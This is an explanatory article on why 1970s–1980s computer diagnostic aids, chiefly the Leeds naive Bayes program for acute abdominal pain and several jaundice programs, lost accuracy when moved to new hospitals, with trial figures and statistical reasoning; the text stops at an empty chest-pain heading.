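# Why computer diagnostic aids of the 1970s and 1980s lost accuracy in new hospitals

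## How the Leeds program diagnosed abdominal pain

Computer diagnostic aids are programs that take facts about a patient and return the diseases most likely to explain them. According to *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006), the first appeared in 1959 and many more followed in the next three decades. Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds in England wrote one of the best known, for patients who arrive at hospital with sudden abdominal pain. In 1971 they ran it alongside the surgeons of one hospital unit. It named the right cause in 91.8% of patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor on each case. Other hospitals usually got poorer results from the program than its developing site (the hospital whose patients and staff supplied the data used to build it).

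The Leeds program used a statistical table of how often patients with each disease had shown each symptom, and it combined those frequencies using Bayes' theorem. It contained no rules of medical reasoning and no account of what an inflamed appendix does to the body.

### Why the team chose acute abdominal pain

Doctors call abdominal pain acute when it is new, undiagnosed and no more than about a week old. De Dombal's group chose it because it is common and has few likely causes in hospital patients. A single surgical unit in Leeds admitted 304 suitable patients in eleven months. Liu and colleagues put the number of known causes at more than 1,000, but three diagnoses account for over 80% of hospital cases.

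Abdominal pain also suited computer diagnosis because of the evidence available. Surgeons of the time judged these patients mainly by what they said and by feeling the abdomen, and much less by laboratory tests, so most of what a doctor knew could fit on a sheet of paper. An operation also often settled the diagnosis within hours, whereas many branches of medicine have no such definite answer. The researchers could therefore score both the program and the doctors against a final diagnosis, meaning the one accepted after surgery, tests or follow-up.

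Diagnosis also had plenty of room for improvement. If a surgeon waits too long, the appendix may burst, and Liu and colleagues give death rates of 1.7% for patients with a perforated appendix and 0.3% for those without. A surgeon who operates too readily will open patients who don't need surgery. By their figures, as many as a quarter of such operations found nothing that needed surgery (a "negative laparotomy"), while delays still led to perforation in up to a fifth of appendicitis cases. Operating more readily would prevent some perforations but cause more unnecessary operations, and operating less readily would do the reverse, so only better diagnosis could reduce both.

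The program chose among seven categories. Six were diseases:

- appendicitis
- cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder
- small-bowel obstruction
- pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas
- perforated peptic ulcer, a hole in the wall of the stomach or duodenum
- diverticular disease, which affects small pouches in the wall of the colon

The seventh category was non-specific abdominal pain, the label for pain that settles or that doctors investigate without finding a cause. It was by far the largest category, with about half the patients, who were alike mainly in having none of the other six conditions. The Leeds team also included a few patients with conditions that did not call for surgery, such as urinary infections. The grouping makes sense for a surgeon, who urgently needs to decide whether to operate.

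### From the bedside to the printout

The process began with a structured, printed form that made every doctor record the same findings in the same terms. These findings came from the ordinary interview and examination. The doctor asks where the pain began and where it is now, how long it has lasted, what makes it worse, whether the patient has vomited or lost appetite, and whether anything similar has happened before. The doctor then looks at the abdomen and presses on it, checking for signs such as rebound tenderness, a stab of pain when the examiner's hand lets go.

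The Leeds group knew that doctors do not all mean the same thing by the same clinical terms. According to Hasman's commentary on their work, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, they tested every candidate item for observer variation, meaning how much clinicians disagreed when recording it. They discarded the items that clinicians interpreted very differently and carefully defined the rest. Hasman counts this among the project's main strengths, and it was unusual for its day. But it could only remove disagreement among the clinicians the group had studied.

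A research assistant then typed the findings into the computer. Clinicians needed no knowledge of computing because they filled in a form and later read a printout, both in English.

The program stored two kinds of number. The first was the prior probability of each disease, which is how common the disease is among all the patients seen, whatever their findings. The second was the finding frequency, the share of patients with a given disease in whom doctors record a given symptom or sign. A finding frequency of 70% for rebound tenderness in appendicitis would mean that doctors had recorded the sign in 70 of every 100 appendicitis patients. The program needed a finding frequency for every finding in every disease.

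De Dombal's team took these figures from the records of real patients. This was laborious, so several researchers of the period preferred to ask experienced doctors to estimate the numbers. The team tested that approach by running the program on clinicians' estimates and comparing the results with those from the patient data. Hasman reports that performance dropped significantly with the estimates, and that the team concluded large surveys of actual patients were still necessary.

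The program printed a list of the diseases with a probability beside each. When the researchers scored the program, they counted the disease at the top of the list as the "computer's diagnosis", though they disliked the phrase. They compared the program to a stethoscope, which extends what a doctor can hear but doesn't make a diagnosis. A doctor who disagreed with the printout could ignore it or take it as a reason to look again.

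### The calculation

The method goes by the name of naive Bayes. It multiplies prior probabilities by finding frequencies as if findings were independent within each disease. For a disease D and recorded findings s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the program worked out a score:

score(D) = P(D) × P(s₁ | D) × P(s₂ | D) × … × P(sₙ | D)

Here P(D) is the prior probability of the disease, and P(s₁ | D) is the frequency of the first finding among patients who have it. The program computed this score for all seven categories and divided each score by their total. The printout showed the resulting probabilities, which add up to 100%.

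When there are only two possible diseases, the arithmetic is easier to follow using odds, which are the probability of one disease divided by the probability of the other. Odds of 3 mean the first disease has a probability of 75%. Each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often doctors record that finding in patients with the first disease than in patients with the second.

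For example, consider a patient who has either appendicitis or non-specific pain. The 1971 patients included 85 with appendicitis and 149 with non-specific pain, so the starting odds of appendicitis are 85 ÷ 149, or 0.57. The other figures in this example are invented. If doctors record rebound tenderness in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain, its likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5. The patient also has a second finding, with a likelihood ratio of 4.

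| Step | Multiply by | Odds of appendicitis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | – | 0.57 | 36% |
| Rebound tenderness present | 3.5 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Second finding present | 4 | 8.0 | 89% |

At first the patient probably had nothing serious, but the findings made it probable that surgery was needed. Absent findings also change the probabilities. If the doctor had looked for rebound tenderness and not found it, the ratio would have been 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375, and that finding alone would have cut the chance of appendicitis from 36% to 18%.

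The example compares two named diseases to avoid a problem with the more familiar comparison, between patients who have a disease and all those who do not. Szolovits describes the problem in a 1995 tutorial, *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*. "Not appendicitis" is a mixture of six other categories. The frequency of rebound tenderness in that mixture depends on the proportions of gallbladder disease, non-specific pain and the rest, so the ratio can change even if the frequency of every finding within each disease is fixed. Szolovits adds that a number of published papers had missed this. The full seven-way calculation avoids the problem because it keeps each disease separate.

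### What the method takes for granted

An older name for naive Bayes is "idiot Bayes", which Szolovits explains as a comment on its simplicity and not necessarily on its quality. The method makes strong assumptions, including that each patient has exactly one of the listed diseases. Assuming a single disease is mostly harmless for sudden illness, since two unrelated acute diseases seldom strike the same person in the same week. The assumption that the disease is on the list is more of a problem, because the seven probabilities add up to 100% even when the patient has something else.

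The most criticized assumption was that findings are independent among patients with the same disease. Under this assumption, appendicitis patients with rebound tenderness, for example, are no more likely than other appendicitis patients to have any of the remaining findings. This is doubtful because several of the classic signs come from irritation of the same membrane and tend to occur together.

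The Leeds program used the independence assumption anyway because it greatly reduced the data needed. Thirty yes-or-no findings can occur in more than a billion combinations, and no hospital could ever see enough patients to count how often each combination occurs with each disease. If the findings are assumed to be independent, thirty frequencies per disease are enough.

When two findings overlap, the program counts the same evidence twice. If the invented patient's second finding were simply rebound tenderness under another name, it would appear in exactly the same people and add no information, so the correct odds would stay at 2.0, or 67%. The program would still multiply by 3.5 a second time, reach odds of 7.0 and print 87%. Liu and colleagues note that this kind of calculation tends to give overoptimistic predictions for this reason.

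Appendicitis still ranks first, whether its probability is 67% or 87%. A program can overstate its probabilities and still put the right disease at the top of the list, which partly explains why so crude a method did well when researchers scored it only on its first choice. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* (online 2018) compared several designs, from statistical to knowledge-based, on 1,270 past cases of abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin. Programs that allowed for interactions between findings were not significantly more accurate than those that ignored them. These patients differed from the Leeds ones and had a different set of diseases, so the result may not apply to Leeds, but it suggests that assuming independence was a smaller handicap in this field than it seems. Hasman similarly reports that in the early years of the field as a whole,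 researchers tried decision trees and other statistical techniques as well as Bayes, and found that the choice of technique mattered less than the relevance of the data.

### Counted patients and expert rules

Later in the 1970s, a different kind of medical program, the expert system, attracted most of the attention. An expert system stores knowledge explicitly, usually as a large number of if-then rules, and a separate part of the program draws conclusions from it. The best-known medical example was MYCIN, built at Stanford University to advise on serious infections. Specialists supplied its rules and the numbers attached to them.

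Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised MYCIN's way of handling uncertainty partly in reaction to the difficulties of idiot Bayes. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), a commentary on their work, describes how they asked experts to rate their belief or disbelief in a conclusion on a scale from 1 to 10. In such a scheme, full belief means that everyone with the evidence has the disease. The method was not a complete break with probability. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* converts physicians' estimates of this kind into ratios of probabilities, puts them into Bayes' theorem, and has to assume independence again to combine two or more pieces of evidence.

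The Leeds program differed from expert systems mainly in the source of its numbers. An expert system's numbers are opinions, which a specialist can inspect, defend and revise. The Leeds program used numbers drawn from what particular doctors had recorded about particular patients. The team's experiment with clinicians' estimates suggests that these records were the better source for diagnosing abdominal pain, at least in further patients in Leeds.

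### The trial of 1971

The program became well known through a trial that ran from 1 January to 1 December 1971 in the professorial surgical unit of the General Infirmary at Leeds. The results appeared in April 1972. The researchers tried to include every patient admitted as an emergency whose main complaint was abdominal pain of less than a week. They excluded repeat admissions, two patients who could give no history (one a two-week-old baby), and one patient in whom appendicitis remained in doubt even after the operation, leaving 304 patients.

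The computer received the findings that the registrar had recorded when first seeing each patient. (A registrar is a surgeon partway through training, above the newly qualified house surgeon and below the consultant.) The researchers withheld the printout from the clinical team so that it could not influence treatment. They recorded each doctor's diagnosis and later compared the doctors' and the computer's diagnoses with the final one.

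The program was right in 279 of the 304 patients (91.8%), and the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%). Registrars, whose findings the program used, were right in 77.0% of cases, and house surgeons were right in 72.2% of the cases for which they gave a diagnosis. The diagnosis made on admission matched the final one in only 44.8% of cases.

| Final diagnosis | Patients | Program right | Senior clinician right |
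|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific abdominal pain | 149 | 136 | 117 |
| Appendicitis | 85 | 84 | 75 |
| Cholecystitis | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Pancreatitis | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Perforated peptic ulcer | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Diverticular disease | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 304 | 279 (91.8%) | 242 (79.6%) |

Most of the gap between the senior clinicians and the program comes from the first two rows. The clinicians misdiagnosed 27 patients with non-specific pain as having appendicitis, while the program misdiagnosed six. More than twenty patients had an operation that found nothing to treat. Six patients who had appendicitis, but whom the doctors first diagnosed with non-specific pain, waited over eight hours for surgery. The rows for the rarer diseases contain so few patients that one or two cases would noticeably change the results.

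Overall accuracy, the percentage in the bottom row, does not show which kinds of error a program makes, but sensitivity and specificity do. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a test identifies. For appendicitis, the program's sensitivity was 84 out of 85, or 99%, and the senior clinicians' was 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. If the patients with non-specific pain represent those without appendicitis, the program's specificity was about 96% and the clinicians' was 82%. A doctor can raise one of these figures at the expense of the other by diagnosing appendicitis more or less readily, but the program scored higher than the clinicians on both.

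Neither measure uses the percentages on the printout. Those should be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match outcomes. If a program is well calibrated, the diagnoses to which it gives 80% are right 80% of the time. The Leeds team reported that the program gave the eventual diagnosis an average probability of 84.7%. That is encouraging, but it does not test calibration, which would require grouping the patients by the probability on their printouts and checking how often the program was right in each group.

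The trial compared the program with the doctors fairly, and if anything its design favoured the doctors. Senior clinicians often saw the patient hours after the registrar had, when the signs had become clearer, while the program used only the first set of findings. The researchers also counted as program errors eight patients whose disease was not on its list and two for whom the clinicians could not agree on which findings to enter. Without those ten patients, its accuracy would have been 94.9%. The team rejected that figure as unrealistic because no ward can guarantee that every patient will have one of the seven conditions on the program's list.

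The trial could not show how the program would perform with other doctors' findings, because every set of findings came from a registrar in the researchers' own unit at one teaching hospital. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), Adams, Chan and colleagues reported on a later version that ran on desktop computers in eight centres. Their results fell short of the original ones, which they attributed to the patients being examined by more junior doctors.

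## How accurate the Leeds program was in other hospitals

The largest test of the Leeds program outside its original ward was the trial that Adams and colleagues published in 1986. De Dombal was one of the investigators, and his group at the University of Leeds analysed the data. The team wanted to find out whether the program would transfer to various types of hospital, where "transfer" means use anywhere other than the site that developed it. They also asked whether doctors who had never used a microcomputer could use the program, and whether patients and the health service would benefit.

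### The 1986 trial in eight centres

The eight centres were Sunderland, Middlesbrough and Northallerton in the north of England, Winchester and Brighton in the south, Whipps Cross in London, and two hospitals in Leeds. One of the Leeds hospitals was the General Infirmary, where the 1971 trial had taken place, although the computer was now in the accident and emergency department. The Leeds hospitals supplied 5,555 (44%) of the 12,662 patients who came in while the computer was available, so the trial was only partly a test of how well the program transferred to new hospitals.

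More than 250 doctors took part and saw 16,737 patients with acute abdominal pain. In four centres, the researchers compared about a year of ordinary practice with two years in which doctors had the computer. In the other four, they also wanted to separate the effect of the computer from the effects of the structured form and of feedback on doctors' performance, so they divided the 112 doctors there into four groups. One group used only the form, one had the form and the computer, one had the form and feedback, and one had all three. The design mainly measured the doctors' performance, but it also produced a score for the program.

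The 1986 version of the program compared each new patient with 6,000 patients from 13 countries, whose records the World Organisation of Gastroenterology had made available. It no longer relied on the original Leeds table, which, according to Liu and colleagues, came from a database of 600 patients. The larger database gives steadier estimates of how often each finding occurs, especially in the rarer diseases, but its figures are averages over many hospitals and may not fit any one of them. A poor result in Winchester, for example, would therefore not show that the Leeds figures were wrong for Winchester, because the program wasn't using them.

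The trial did not run every patient's details through the computer. Doctors completed a structured form in 9,751 of the 12,610 cases where the trial's rules called for one. The researchers encouraged doctors to consult the computer at once in 7,757 cases, and a doctor or research assistant did so in about three-quarters of them. This left 5,739 patients for whom the team had both a printout and a final diagnosis. The program's most probable diagnosis was correct for 3,911 of them (68.2%).

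That figure leaves out patients whom the doctors never put through the computer because the diagnosis seemed obvious. When Adams and colleagues added those cases, the program's accuracy rose to just over 70%. The 1971 trial had included easy cases along with hard ones, so 70% is the fairer number to compare with the original 91.8%. By that measure, the program's error rate rose from 8% to nearly 30%.

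Breakdowns were too rare to explain the difference. Hardware faults put the computers out of action less than 1% of the time, and the project team knew of no occasion when a software fault stopped anyone from using the system. The team's explanation was that the doctors examining the patients were more junior than the registrars of 1971. They were house surgeons in four centres and senior house officers, one grade higher, in the rest. The researchers added that their results resembled those from two district hospitals, Airedale and Bangour, where junior doctors had also used the system. Their explanation is plausible, since the program can only work with the findings it is given. But the trial had no comparison group of registrars, so it could not show how much seniority mattered.

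Another difference between the two trials probably helped the program in 1986. Unlike the clinical team in 1971, doctors in the later trial saw the printout while they were still deciding what to do, so it could have influenced their final diagnosis. The risk is greatest for patients who went home without an operation, because no surgeon looked inside to check. The project leaders agreed in advance on what would count as a correct diagnosis, and at least two people checked each record, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Any such influence would have raised the program's score, so the true loss of accuracy would be larger than the measured loss.

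The program's score of 68.2% is less impressive than it first appears, because many patients had non-specific abdominal pain. A program that gave that diagnosis every time would have been right in 49% of cases in 1971. At the three large centres that had the computer in the emergency department, it would have been right in 64%, since 5,825 of the 9,150 patients seen with the computer available had non-specific pain. The comparison with 68.2% is not exact, because that score comes from 5,739 patients who are not the same group as the 9,150.

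### Results for appendicitis

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for comparing hospitals, because it depends so heavily on how many patients have the commonest diagnosis. Liu and colleagues criticized the many researchers who gave it as their main result. They concentrated on appendicitis, where a quick decision about surgery matters most, and worked out sensitivity and specificity for every study that gave enough detail. Their review covers the 1971 Leeds trial and five tests of the same program elsewhere:

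- Horrocks and colleagues (1976) tried it on 104 patients in Sherbrooke, Canada.
- Staniland and colleagues (1980) tried it on 313 patients in Akershus county, Norway.
- Kirkeby and Riso (1987) tried it on 77 patients at a small Norwegian county hospital.
- Wellwood and colleagues (1992) studied 5,193 patients in Britain, 1,985 of whom count towards the program's results.
- Kraemer and colleagues (1993) tried it on 1,254 patients in six German surgical departments.

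The diagnostic odds ratio combines sensitivity and specificity into a single number. It equals the number of correct positives times the number of correct negatives, divided by the product of the false positives and the false negatives. A test that does no better than chance scores 1, and there is no upper limit.

In the 1971 trial the program recognized 84 patients with appendicitis and missed one. Among the patients without appendicitis, it correctly cleared 208 and wrongly gave nine the diagnosis:

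(84 × 208) ÷ (9 × 1) = 17,472 ÷ 9 ≈ 1,941

At Kirkeby and Riso's hospital it recognized 13 patients with appendicitis and missed five. It cleared 31 of the others and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 28:

(13 × 31) ÷ (28 × 5) = 403 ÷ 140 ≈ 2.9

| Study | Place | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dombal 1972 | Leeds | 84/85 (99%) | 208/217 (96%) | 1,941 |
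| Horrocks 1976 | Canada | 31/34 (91%) | 69/70 (99%) | 713 |
| Staniland 1980 | Norway | 83/102 (81%) | 164/211 (78%) | 15 |
| Kirkeby 1987 | Norway | 13/18 (72%) | 31/59 (53%) | 2.9 |
| Wellwood 1992 | Britain | 82/130 (63%) | 1,757/1,855 (95%) | 31 |
| Kraemer 1993 | Germany | 111/211 (53%) | 938/1,043 (90%) | 9.9 |

Liu and colleagues reviewed about 30 tests of diagnostic aids for abdominal pain, including score sheets and neural networks. The Leeds program had the highest sensitivity in any of these tests when it was used in Leeds, and the lowest when it was used in Germany.

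The odds ratios in the last column exaggerate the contrast, because when a test makes very few errors, the ratio depends on one or two patients. If the program had missed two cases of appendicitis in 1971 instead of one, its ratio would have been 959 instead of 1,941, though its accuracy would have barely changed. The patient counts show the size of the change better. In Leeds the program missed one of 85 patients with appendicitis. In the five later tests it missed 175 of 495, more than a third. False alarms rose much less, from 4% of the patients without appendicitis to 9%. These totals are only a rough summary, since most of the patients come from the British and German studies. The reviewers declined to calculate an average sensitivity or specificity because the results varied so much.

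### The Canadian and Norwegian tests

In Canada the program did nearly as well as in Leeds. It made four errors about appendicitis in 104 patients, and its specificity was slightly higher than in the original trial. Because there were so few patients, the 95% confidence interval (the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data) is wide, from about 70 to about 7,000. The Leeds figure of 1,941 is well inside that range, so this test gives no firm evidence that the program lost accuracy.

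There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. Two of the paper's three authors, Horrocks and de Dombal, had worked on the Leeds program, and they called the paper a preliminary report. Liu and colleagues classify the study as retrospective, meaning that the researchers looked back at past patients, whereas in the 1971 trial they had entered each patient's findings before anyone knew the diagnosis. Someone who takes findings from old notes may already know the diagnosis and unintentionally record the details that fit it. This is a general weakness of retrospective studies, and there is no evidence that it affected this one.

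The Leeds team also took part in the test in Akershus, where the program did much worse. It missed 19 of 102 patients with appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed the disease in 47 of the 211 others (22%, compared with 4% in Leeds). Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs only from about 8 to 28. When the researchers replaced the program's figures with data from Norwegian patients and reran the analysis, the program's overall accuracy rose. Their paper did not give enough detail for the reviewers to calculate the new sensitivity and specificity.

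Kirkeby and Riso's ratio of 2.9 is the lowest in the table, but it rests on only 18 patients with appendicitis. The confidence interval runs from 0.9 to about 9, so the program may have been no better than chance at this hospital or nearly as good as in Germany. Even the top of that range is far below the Leeds result, so the test is evidence that accuracy fell, but not a good measure of how much.

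The doctors at the same hospital also did badly. They recognized appendicitis in 14 of the 18 patients who had it, one more than the program, but correctly ruled it out in only 23 of the 59 others, compared with the program's 31. Their odds ratio was about 2.2. Both the doctors and the program did poorly, so the patients may have been unusually hard to diagnose. The program might therefore have made some of these errors in Leeds too, given the same patients.

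### The two largest tests

In the British and German studies, the program seldom diagnosed appendicitis in patients who did not have it, but it missed 48 of the 130 cases in Britain and 100 of the 211 in Germany. These results are the most precise in the table because they come from the most patients.

The British figures also show how an overall percentage can mislead. The program was right about whether a patient had appendicitis in 1,839 of 1,985 cases, or 92.6%, which is similar to the original Leeds accuracy. But only 130 of these patients had appendicitis, so a program that never diagnosed it would have been right in 93.5% of cases while missing all 130.

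Doctors using the program also need to know how often a patient it labels as having appendicitis really has it. In Leeds in 1971, 84 of the 93 patients given that label had appendicitis, or 90%. The figure was 82 of 180, or 46%, in the British study and 111 of 216, or 51%, in Germany. Part of this drop occurred because appendicitis was rarer among the patients in those two studies.

The 1992 British study is probably not separate evidence from the 1986 trial. Adams and colleagues list 5,194 patients from Whipps Cross, where Wellwood was a consultant surgeon, and the 1992 study has 5,193, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same people. If so, the later paper is still useful as a close look at one hospital, because the 1986 report doesn't break down the program's accuracy by hospital or by disease.

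The overlap also raises a doubt about the table. Liu and colleagues say the program took its figures from the early Leeds data in all five later tests. At Whipps Cross, however, it would have used the data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries, as it did throughout the 1986 trial. The table may therefore compare two versions of the program as well as six sets of patients. If so, the steep fall in sensitivity at Whipps Cross would be a failure of the larger, international database, not the Leeds one.

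### Tests that the table leaves out

Bjerregaard and colleagues also used the Leeds program on patients in Copenhagen in 1976. In the Netherlands, a University of Groningen thesis, *The acute abdomen. A computer-aided approach to diagnosis*, compared diagnoses in the town of Deventer before and after a computer system arrived. This kind of comparison measures how well a hospital diagnoses with the system's help, not how accurate the program is alone. Another aim of the thesis, more relevant to transfer, was to describe which diseases caused acute abdominal pain in Deventer and which symptoms the patients had. The Leeds program stored figures of both kinds, so a hospital that collects its own can check whether the program's figures suit its patients.

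Liu and colleagues had to leave several studies out of their calculations. Reports from Airedale and Bangour gave only overall accuracy, and they could not calculate sensitivity or specificity from a report on 233 patients at Nacka Hospital in Sweden. They also searched only for papers in English. The five later tests in the table are therefore not a representative sample of the hospitals that used the program.

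### Did the program ever match its Leeds results?

Liu and colleagues concluded that other investigators did not replicate the high performance of 1972, and the table supports them. Kirkeby, Wellwood and Kraemer all reported much lower sensitivity, and none came near the original odds ratio. No large test away from Leeds, and no test by people outside the Leeds team, came close to the 1972 results. The evidence doesn't quite show that the program never did as well anywhere outside Leeds, because in the Canadian test sensitivity was lower than in Leeds but specificity was higher, and 104 patients are too few to tell a slightly worse program from an equally good one.

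Hasman is more favourable, saying that other hospitals could use the program successfully once their clinicians had some training. But Hasman's evidence is mostly about whether doctors and patients did better after the system arrived. They may well have done so even where the program's own diagnoses were much less accurate than in Leeds, so this account doesn't really conflict with the table.

The harshest assessment came from Sutton (1989) in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review written when the early enthusiasm had faded and few hospitals used such systems. Sutton judged the computer less accurate than clinicians and said that it lacked "common sense". A trial that Sutton published the same year gives some support to the claim about accuracy. It tested a related program, also based on Bayes' theorem, on 4,998 patients in Scotland. According to figures in Liu and colleagues, the program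 and the doctors each recognized 81% of appendicitis cases, but the doctors correctly ruled out appendicitis in 90.5% of the other patients and the program in 87.5%. The difference was small, and at Kirkeby and Riso's hospital the computer was better than the doctors at ruling out appendicitis, so Sutton's judgment was true of some hospitals but not others.

Sutton also accused researchers in the field of selective reporting. If hospitals with disappointing results tended not to publish them, the program's real record would be worse than the published one. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its size. The graph usually looks lopsided when small studies with poor results have gone unpublished. Theirs looked roughly symmetrical, which is mildly reassuring, but they warned against reading much into it because such wide variation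 between hospitals can hide a gap in the graph or make one appear.

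## Transfer of programs for jaundice, chest pain and joint disease

The Leeds program's loss of accuracy might have been peculiar to abdominal pain, a complaint in which about half the patients have no identifiable disease. Researchers of the period also built diagnostic aids for jaundice, heart attacks and rheumatic disease, and tested some of them outside the hospitals where they were developed. The closest comparison is a jaundice program from King's College Hospital in London, which used the same kind of calculation as the Leeds program. Its builders tested it at King's and in other hospitals during the same study.

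### The King's College Hospital program

Jaundice is a yellowing of the skin and eyes caused by a build-up of bilirubin, a waste product of old red blood cells. The cause may be "medical", such as hepatitis or cirrhosis, or "surgical", usually a gallstone or tumour blocking the flow of bile. Doctors need to know early which it is, because an operation may relieve a blockage but does not treat hepatitis.

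Knill-Jones (1975) wrote in *The Diagnosis of Jaundice by the Computation of Probabilities* that in the late 1960s doctors in the King's liver unit were getting more and more test results about patients with jaundice but found them no easier to diagnose. The researchers recorded up to 102 items for each patient: 45 from the history, 12 physical signs, 34 laboratory results and 11 from a liver scan. They had a final diagnosis for 309 patients, based on the outcome, a biopsy or surgery. They used these patients to work out how often each finding occurred in each of 11 diseases.

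The program stopped calculating once a diagnosis reached a probability above 96%, even if it had not used every item. The researchers called such a diagnosis "certain", but it could still be wrong.

The team first tried the program on 65 new patients at King's. Using information available early in the hospital stay, it identified the correct cause, out of 11, in 71% of them. On the simpler choice between medical and surgical jaundice, it was right for 58 of the 65 (89%).

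Most people with jaundice go to ordinary hospitals, so the researchers extended the study to four district hospitals in south-east London. They also added the 65 test patients to the database. *Use of computer program for diagnosing jaundice in district hospitals* (1975) gives the results for 135 patients in the liver unit and 84 in the district hospitals.

| Share of diagnoses that were right | First test at King's (65 patients) | Liver unit (135 patients) | District hospitals (84 patients) |
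|---|---|---|---|
| One of 11 causes, all patients | 71% | 69% | 62% |
| One of 11 causes, "certain" only | 89% | 77% | 88% |
| Medical or surgical, all patients | 89% | 86% | 77% |
| Medical or surgical, "certain" only | 94% | 95% | 95% |

For the 11 causes, the program was right in about 93 of the 135 liver unit patients and 52 of the 84 district patients. Its accuracy was seven percentage points lower in the district hospitals, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points higher to 20 points lower. A 20-point drop would be nearly as large as the Leeds program's between 1971 and 1986. The nine-point gap for medical or surgical jaundice could also be due to chance. The study therefore gives no firm evidence of a loss, but it is too small to show that jaundice programs kept their accuracy in new hospitals better than the abdominal pain program did.

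Among the "certain" diagnoses, the order of the hospitals reverses, with 77% right in the liver unit and 88% in the district hospitals. This does not show that the program worked better in the district hospitals, because the comparison covers only the 116 of 219 patients (53%) who received a "certain" diagnosis. If that share was the same in both places, the figures come from about 72 liver unit patients and 44 district patients, and chance could also explain this gap. Knill-Jones described the district result as comparable to the teaching hospital's, but that comparison used the 89% from the earlier test of 65 patients, not the liver unit's 77% in the extended study.

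The program must then have been less accurate in the district hospitals for the other half of the patients, those without a "certain" diagnosis. Again assuming equal shares, it was right in about a third of these patients in the district hospitals, compared with about 60% in the liver unit. One possible reason is that the district hospitals saw more people whose jaundice was a complication of another illness, such as heart failure or septicaemia (a severe infection of the blood). The program's list of 11 diseases did not include these illnesses, so it could not diagnose such patients correctly. Six extra such patients would account for the whole seven-point gap. The researchers proposed adding more diagnoses and keeping two separate databases.

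Knill-Jones was less worried about the diseases already on the list. District hospitals would see them in different proportions, but the most common was no more than ten times as common as the rarest, and a patient's test results could easily outweigh a difference of that size. In the original 309 patients, tumours blocking the bile ducts were about nine times as common as Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition. In the 1971 Leeds trial, by contrast, non-specific pain was 37 times as common as diverticular disease.

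King's and its neighbours were also in the same part of one city, and their patients belonged to a single study. A hospital in another country, with different laboratories and referral habits, would have been a harder test.

### The Copenhagen jaundice chart

A Danish group took its jaundice aid to two other countries. In 1984 Matzen and colleagues in Copenhagen published a "pocket diagnostic chart", also known as the COMIK chart, which a doctor could use without a computer by adding and subtracting points for a patient's findings. Separate totals distinguish obstructive from non-obstructive jaundice, acute from chronic disease, and benign from malignant disease.

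The researchers obtained the points by logistic regression, which estimates the weights of all the findings together. When two findings overlap, it can give each less weight, so the chart should be less prone to the double counting that affects naive Bayes.

The copy of the chart in *Logistic regression equation* includes many items on which two doctors would seldom disagree. Being 65 or older counts for up to 12 points, and a high blood level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase for up to 11. Known cirrhosis, earlier gallstones and treatment for heart failure also count. But the chart still relies partly on physical examination, and one of its heaviest weights, up to 16 points, is for Courvoisier's sign, a swollen, painless gallbladder that the doctor can feel.

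The Copenhagen researchers also built a program, separate from the pocket chart, that used Bayes' theorem and data from 1,002 consecutive jaundiced patients. It assigned 76% of the patients with a final diagnosis to the correct one of 13 categories, and 75% of 108 further patients. This result shows that a jaundice aid built from a large series could perform about as well on new patients as on the patients whose data were used to build it.

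Lindberg and colleagues tested the pocket chart on patients in Stockholm and described its applicability there as "proved" in the title of their 1987 paper. The result is evidence in the chart's favour, but four of the paper's five authors had helped to create the chart and so had an interest in its success. The early Canadian test of the Leeds program had much the same weakness. Stockholm is also a fairly easy place to test a Danish aid.

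Segaar and colleagues, including two of the Copenhagen developers, published a Dutch transfer of the chart in 1988. Segaar then made transfer a central question of a doctoral thesis, *Decision support for the differential diagnosis of jaundice* (1991), arguing that patients differ greatly from one hospital to another and that doctors should adapt their diagnostic methods accordingly. Segaar also proposed that researchers should consider how well a model's figures will transfer while they are still choosing what to put into it. A finding that is very informative at the developing site may still be a poor choice if its frequency varies between hospitals.

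The thesis used the records of two groups of jaundiced patients, one of 100 and one of 214, at Dijkzigt Hospital in Rotterdam. Segaar found that other doctors and hospitals had referred many of them. Referred patients are not a random sample of people with jaundice, because doctors often don't refer the easy cases.

Later work in Rotterdam gives some indirect evidence that the Danish figures were still informative there. Segaar, Wilson and Habbema (1992), in *Test Selection in Jaundice*, used the COMIK algorithm to estimate each patient's diagnosis. They then used that estimate and a proposed set of guidelines to predict which further tests the doctors would order. For most tests, the predictions agreed with the doctors' choices more often than expected by chance. This would be unlikely if the estimates had been worthless in Rotterdam. But the agreement does not measure diagnostic accuracy,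 because doctors can order the predicted test even when the algorithm has the diagnosis wrong.

One plausible reason the chart transferred well between hospitals is that it relies on age, past illness and blood tests. Age means the same thing in Copenhagen and Stockholm, and laboratories can convert their results to a common scale. This explanation is a guess, however, because these items were not tested separately from the rest in any evaluation of the chart.

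Unlike jaundice aids that depended on patient counts, ICTERUS, from Turin, was an expert system. In *Validation of ICTERUS, a Knowledge-based Expert System for Jaundice Diagnosis*, Molino, Marzuoli and colleagues (2000) tested it on a very large collection of European cases and judged its conclusions reliable in about 70% of those eligible. This figure cannot be used to rank ICTERUS against the King's system, although their results look similar, because the two systems had different lists of diseases and different rules for which patients to include.

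### Chest pain and heart disease

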